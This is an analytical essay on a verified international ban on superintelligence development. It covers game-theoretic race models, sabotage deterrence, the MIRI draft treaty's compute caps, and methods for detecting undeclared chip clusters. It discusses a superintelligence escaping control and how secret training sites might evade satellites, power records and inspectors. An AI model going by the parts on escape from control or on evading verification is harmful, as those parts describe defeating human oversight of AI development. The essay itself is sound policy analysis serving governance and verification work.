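American export officials are trying to keep AI chips out of China against the wishes of its government. Under a ban, each government would have to restrain its own companies, which is easier in practice. An American inspector with a warrant can enter a data center in Texas, read its electricity bills and question its engineers, while a BIS agent needs a foreign government's permission to look at a server in Malaysia. The companies that can afford a frontier training run are few and well known, and their employees can report violations to the authorities.

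The politics are much harder. Export controls cost Nvidia its sales in only one foreign market, yet the company won repeated concessions. In late 2025 Congress dropped from the annual defence bill a measure that would have given American buyers priority for chips, and within weeks Trump approved sales of the H200 to China. The fees of 15% and 25% gave the government a financial interest in allowing sales. A ban on strong AI would take away the main business of some of the most valuable companies in America, whose owners and employees vote and donate there. A Chinese ban would do the same to companies that Beijing's five-year plan depends on.

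A ban also has to meet a higher standard than export controls, which are useful if they slow a rival down, even if a few per cent of chips leak. If inspectors enforcing a ban lost track of 1% of the 14 million processors that American companies planned to install in 2025, 140,000 chips would be missing. If those chips were as fast as H100s, they could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about three weeks. The inspectors would have to find the site by its power use.

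The record may understate how well a ban could be enforced, because China's government never accepted the American controls and had no reason to help enforce them. If it agreed to a ban because it feared strong AI as much as the US government did, its customs officers, power companies and police would also be looking for hidden chips.

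## Theories of rivalry and designs for a verified ban

Neither the United States nor China could expect to gain much by stopping alone, because it would give up any lead it has and somebody else might still build the system it feared. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) guess that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

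### Two games

Game theorists study choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose two states can each stop or race. The table shows the payoff to one state, where a higher number means a better result, and its rival faces the same choices.

| | Rival stops | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

Racing earns a state 4 instead of 3 if its rival stops, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Each state therefore races whatever the other does, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 3 if both had stopped. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, and it fits Trump's view that whoever wins with AI wins.

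These payoffs assume that the winner can control what it builds. Suppose instead that a superintelligence escapes control with probability *p*, and that this is worth −6 to both states, whoever built it. Whenever at least one state races, its payoff becomes (1 − *p*) times the old number, minus 6*p*. If *p* is 20%, the table changes to:

| | Rival stops | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 3 | −1.2 |
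| Race | 2 | −0.4 |

Now a state does better to stop if its rival stops, and to race if its rival races. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if none of them runs off after a hare. The right choice depends on trust. If *t* is the chance that the rival stops, stopping is better when

t > (1 − p) ÷ 9p.

At a *p* of 20%, a state should stop if it thinks the chance that its rival will stop is above 44%. At a *p* of 50%, that chance need only be above 11%. At 10%, the state would have to be certain that its rival will stop, and below 10% the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. The payoffs are invented, and the 10% cutoff depends on them. If a government counted the disaster as −96, the cutoff would be 1%.

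Two leaders who agree about the rivalry can still disagree about a ban if only one of them thinks winning the race is survivable. Scher and colleagues call the race "lose-lose" and regard the temptation to cheat as an illusion. But if one government, say Beijing, believes it could control a superintelligence, it will race, and Washington then does better to race too, even if it's frightened.

Inspections help in both games. In the stag hunt they raise *t*. In the prisoner's dilemma they make cheating pay less. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability *d*, early enough for the other state to start racing again. Cheating then earns

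4 × (1 − d) + 1 × d = 4 − 3d,

which is less than 3 once *d* exceeds one third. Two governments that both expect winning to be safe could therefore still keep a ban, provided that inspectors were reasonably good and quick.

### Competition and safety precautions

A developer in a hurry may take more risks, but the second game treats the danger as fixed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which competition determines how dangerous the winner's AI is. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins the race. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

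A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, so at an enmity of 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is small, a team gains more from skimping on safety than from skill.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases the cut only adds risk, at a cost of ε/*n*. The two effects balance when

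s = μ ÷ (e × n),

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. The authors also solve the cases in which teams know their own capability or everybody's. With μ set to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
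| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

These percentages are useful for showing the direction of each effect, not as forecasts. Less enmity always makes the race safer, and extra teams usually make it more dangerous. More surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities, because a leader who can see a rival close behind cuts back on safety to stay ahead.

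Inspections could reassure each side that its rival has stopped. The model leaves out this benefit because no team in it can stop, so it doesn't show that inspections would do more harm than good. It does give a reason to limit what inspectors report, since they would learn how advanced each side is. They could tell the other side whether a developer is keeping to the limits without revealing how good its researchers are, in case the ban breaks down and the race resumes.

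### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that states can restrain one another without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect rivals to sabotage any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI, using anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think the AI powers are already in this position, because such projects are fairly easy to sabotage. They would combine this deterrence with efforts to keep dangerous AI from rogue actors and to strengthen each country's economy and army.

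In the prisoner's dilemma above, a threat of sabotage reduces the payoff of 4 that a state hopes to get by racing alone. The threat requires neither trust nor a vote in Congress. Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes sabotage escalating from cyberattacks and tampering with models to the destruction of data centers or chip factories. The threat alone might lead countries to police themselves, but countries might also end up carrying it out.

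The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak because the victim of a nuclear attack knows it has happened and can retaliate afterwards, while a saboteur has to act before a superintelligence exists. From outside, a training run looks much the same whether it will produce a better chatbot or something far more dangerous, so a government might attack a harmless project or wait too long to stop a dangerous one. Sabotage may also only delay a project, since the victim can rebuild and may have copies of the weights elsewhere.

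Sabotaging a rival's AI projects also risks war. A strike on a data center in China or the United States would be an attack on a nuclear power, over a project that might have failed anyway. States have sabotaged dangerous programmes without starting a large war. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to wreck Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran had no nuclear weapons. Deterrence between the two leading AI powers would work better if both knew exactly which projects would provoke an attack, and they would have to negotiate something like a treaty to settle that.

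### The MIRI draft and its limits

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have written the most detailed draft of such a treaty. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The draft presumes that any unauthorised development above its limits aims at superintelligence, so officials would not have to test for that ability.

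| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| More than 10²³ operations of further training on an existing model | Prohibited |
| More than 10²² operations, but below the prohibitions | Reported beforehand; American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site |
| Less than 10²² operations | Free |

The cap of 10²⁴ is a tenth of the level at which the Sanders-Casar pause would begin. A training run at the cap costs about $1.4 million at the chip rents assumed earlier, and a model with 70 billion parameters would reach it after training on 2.4 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took about three times as much computation as the cap allows. The proposal sets a low cap because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better methods will make small runs more powerful. The technical body that runs the treaty could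 allow exceptions, such as for medical systems or self-driving cars.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which specify a cap on training. Of those four, one would prohibit runs above 10²⁵ operations and two would prohibit only runs above 10²⁷. The choice of threshold matters a great deal for enforcement, as the discussion of hidden data center sizes will show.

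The draft would also require any cluster with more computing power or chip memory than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Separate groups of chips would count as one cluster if their owners linked them to work together. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals.

The registration limit and the training cap are meant to fit together. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, twice its speed on the 16-bit numbers assumed earlier. If developers get half of that in practice, 16 chips reach the cap in

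10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds,

or two years. They reach the 10²² level in about a week. With 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, the cap would take about five years. An unregistered cluster could therefore break the cap only very slowly.

The memory limit would also affect models that are already public. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold the 4-bit version of Alibaba's largest open model, which takes up about 1,450. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using open-weight models, but under their draft, anyone who wanted to run this one at full speed would probably need a declared facility.

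### Rules on chips and research

Member states would have 120 days to find their clusters, move them into declared facilities and register them. They would then update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until officials had certified their destruction.

Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data center, which is feasible while so few companies make them. Production would stop wherever inspectors could not track the chips. Members could normally buy chips from one another but would need approval from the treaty's governing council to buy chipmaking machines, because a country could use the machines to build up its own supply of chips and then withdraw from the treaty.

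States outside the treaty would normally get neither. This might persuade many to join, especially if the United States and China asked them to, but it is less likely to sway a state that already has enough chips. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also doubt that shared export controls would last if a member decided to break them.

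The most controversial rules concern research. The draft would restrict work on better ways to train general AI, on training spread across many sites, and on faster or more efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain free. The authors admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but think the compute limits would soon fail without it. They assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. A single H100 could then do the work of today's 16 after

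log 16 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.5 years,

and the authorities would have to start monitoring people's own computers. Anyone who wants a lasting compute limit but no limits on research has to explain why this would not happen.

Enforcing the research rules would be intrusive. Officials would interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in some organisations. The authors estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough to keep track of. But they concede that small projects would be hard to find, since a new idea may need only a few people and ordinary computers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) is an attempt to work out such methods in more detail.

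In the United States, the research rules would also face a harder constitutional test than a compute cap, because a ban on publishing research restricts ideas directly. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made much information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether that is constitutional, because the government dropped its case against a magazine in 1979.

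### Violations and who decides

The United States and China would be the first members of the council that governs the treaty, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. Other countries could join the council later, but the draft does not guarantee them a vote. This arrangement realistically reflects who has the chips, but it would have more than 190 governments accept limits that two of them can change.

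A country that suspected another of cheating could demand an explanation within five days. It could then ask the council for a challenge inspection, with access to the suspected site within 24 hours. Each country would have to accept up to 20 of these a year. But the council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so China and the United States could each block an inspection on their own territory. Blocking one would look suspicious, but it would leave the other side without proof. The Soviet Union had a similar power under the Biological Weapons Convention.

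If the council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the draft authorizes "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centers. A state that takes such action must explain why and stop once the threat has gone, and the other members promise not to retaliate. These powers also apply to states that never joined. A member that leaves must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters.

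The draft therefore includes deterrence by sabotage and defines the red lines that were missing from it. The threat would be most credible against a small country and least credible against China and the United States, the two countries most able to build a superintelligence, because either could answer a strike with nuclear weapons. Between those two, the treaty would depend mainly on each side believing that the other was complying.

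Critics may also fear that the treaty would concentrate power, since it gathers chips in a few places and has officials watch researchers. Scher and colleagues agree that a government could abuse this, but answer that a superintelligence under human control might otherwise leave perhaps one to ten people with unrivalled power. This reply is strong for anyone who expects such a system soon, but someone who thinks it is many decades away would be accepting surveillance now for protection from a distant danger. The limits could also last for decades, because Scher and colleagues want a record of solved safety problems before anyone lifts them.

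### Finding undeclared chips

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: finding chips that already exist, tracking new ones, and checking what monitored chips do. They consider the first task the hardest, and its difficulty depends mostly on size. The table combines their findings about satellites with the timetable in the MIRI draft.

| Cluster, in H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Can satellites find it? | When MIRI expects it to be registered |
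|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Yes | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Usually | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Not reliably | Day 10 |
| 100 | 4 months | No | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | No | Year 2 |

Satellites find data centers mainly by their cooling equipment, which is distinctive at sites that use 10 megawatts or more. In one test, a program that classified satellite images recognised every data center above that size in its sample and missed the four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that their 10-megawatt limit rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. They also think a state might be able to hide a site of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, though hiding the larger one would be difficult.

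The last column also shows that the draft is inconsistent about timing. Its text requires countries to register every cluster above the limit within 120 days, but the expected time for the smallest ones in its appendix is two years.

A government has to choose between a cap on training computation that is easy to enforce and one that would stop many models. If the cap were 10²⁴ operations, a cluster of 1,000 chips could exceed it in under two weeks, and satellites might well miss the cluster. If the cap were 10²⁷, 10,000 chips would need more than three years to exceed it, so satellites could find nearly every site large enough to matter. But xAI trained Grok 4 with about half that many operations, so the higher cap would allow every model known today.

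Electricity records are similarly more useful for finding large data centers than small ones. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centers above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, few enough to visit, but there were 10,000 to 30,000 above a tenth of a megawatt. The records also can't distinguish AI from other steady uses of power, such as cryptocurrency mining or a paper mill. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found no published study of how often power monitoring raises a false alarm.

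Sales records can help investigators find smaller clusters. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the others, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. A single secret cluster with 1% of those chips could reach the MIRI cap in about a day. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is mainly a problem at the start of a treaty, because hidden stocks would not grow if inspectors tracked every new chip.

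A registry would list each chip and its owner, and the chip itself could help confirm where it is. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. No signal travels faster than light, so an answer that takes 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most

300,000 km/s × 0.01 s ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

away. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. These checks do not help with a chip that nobody has registered.

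### Checking what declared chips do

Once officials know where the chips are, they must tell forbidden training from permitted work. Cloud companies already record which customers use which chips and for how long, because they bill for it. Software can also identify the type of work from its use of power, memory and network connections. In tests with cooperative operators, classifiers recognised AI training with 95% accuracy.

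When violations are rare, a program that correctly classifies 95% of both forbidden and harmless jobs would still raise mostly false alarms. If 10 of 10,000 jobs were forbidden, it would catch 9 or 10 of them but also flag about 500 harmless ones, so only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Inspectors would need another method to separate the real alarms from the false ones.

One possibility is to replay parts of a training run. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals and records which data came next. An inspector picks some intervals at random, repeats the training and compares the results. Suppose a developer has divided a run into 1,000 intervals and lied about a tenth of them. If the inspector replays 20, the chance of finding at least one lie is

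1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%,

for 2% of the original computing. Researchers have shown the principle, but Ansari judges that secure and efficient versions for large runs still need fundamental work. The replay also has to happen on computers that both sides trust, and the inspector may see the developer's secrets.

Most of these checks raise privacy problems. The MIRI draft would require developers to show inspectors all their code and data before a monitored run, and these may include medical records or trade secrets. Inspectors could look at this material but not take copies away. Sensitive government sites could have fewer foreign visitors and more automatic monitoring. Armies and intelligence agencies would surely demand this concession, but it would weaken checks in the places where rivals most expect a secret project.

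Some engineers hope that hardware can verify compliance without revealing secrets. Nvidia's H100 can already produce a signed report about the software it runs, but current versions of this report do not cover work that spans many chips, as all frontier training does. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic that enters and leaves a whole cluster as evidence of what its chips have done. The proposal does not address undeclared chips.

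Checking inference is harder than checking training. Scher and colleagues thought in August 2025 that existing models could do little to advance AI research, so people could keep running them, but they warned that this would change. If a model could do such research, inspectors would have to know what it was being used for, as well as whether anyone was training a new one.

If all these methods failed, inspectors could have the chips switched off and check that they stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this reliable for any site the inspectors control. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from wanting to keep the benefits of existing AI during a ban, so a government frightened enough to give them up would have an easier task.

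### Witnesses and independent layers

People can reveal what instruments miss, especially in a state's own secret project. The MIRI draft would forbid retaliation against whistleblowers, cancel any contract that required their silence and offer them and their families asylum. If 500 people worked on a secret project and each had an independent 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is

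1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 92%.

The Soviet biological weapons programme is a reason to doubt such arithmetic, because it stayed largely secret for more than a decade despite its huge staff. Fear and loyalty affect everyone in a project at once, so the chances that each person will talk are not independent. People would probably be more likely to talk in a country with a free press, which would make an American project easier to expose than a Chinese one. The Chinese government might welcome that difference more than the American government would.

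*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips, two use outside devices that monitor the chips, and the other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. The paper describes the layers as largely independent and argues that each could verify compliance by itself if governments developed it fully. If three independent layers each had a 50% chance of finding a violation, at least one would find it 87.5% of the time. But a small site with few staff is harder to detect through satellites, power records and witnesses, so the figure for such a site would be lower.

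### Which methods are ready

Ansari reviewed 20 hardware-related methods in April 2026 and found that the ones a treaty most needs are the least developed. The table uses his ratings where he gives them.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors on site | Which chips are present and whether they are on | Ready |
| Cloud billing records | Who used declared chips, and for how long | In use |
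| Satellite images and power records | Large sites, but not their purpose | In use |
| Workload classifiers | Whether chips are training AI | Tested with cooperative operators |
| Chip registry and timed location checks | Where registered chips are | Needs engineering, no basic research |
| Replaying parts of a run | Whether a declared run is genuine | Research stage |
| Tamper-resistant counters in chips | How many operations a chip has done | No working prototype |
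| Code signatures from several governments before each run | That all of them approved it | Idea only |

Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure counters, and another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. If they started at the end of 2026, the counters would be widespread between 2032 and 2034. Scher and colleagues hope that engineers could adapt existing chips in one to two years once the technology was ready. Until then, a ban would depend on on-site inspectors.

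Inspecting the largest sites would take a manageable number of people. American nuclear power plants each have two resident government inspectors. If the United States and China each sent two inspectors to every data center above 10 megawatts, they would need between 1,340 and 5,300 in all, based on the 2023 count of sites. That is far more people than the Bureau of Industry and Security has for all American export controls, but few compared with an army or a tax authority. Inspecting smaller clusters would take many more people, unless those clusters were moved into larger centers.

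Governments could start with less ambitious checks. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using export controls to test methods that a later treaty might need. Independent audits of whether exporters know their customers are already fairly established and not very intrusive. Audits of how much computing power cloud companies provide to each customer are newer and more intrusive, but officials would learn more from them about who could train a large model. Scher and colleagues also describe a gradual path to their treaty. The two countries would first exchange information and set up direct channels between officials, as Trump and Xi agreed to do in September. Later they would test inspections together and notify each other of large training runs, before either had to give anything up.
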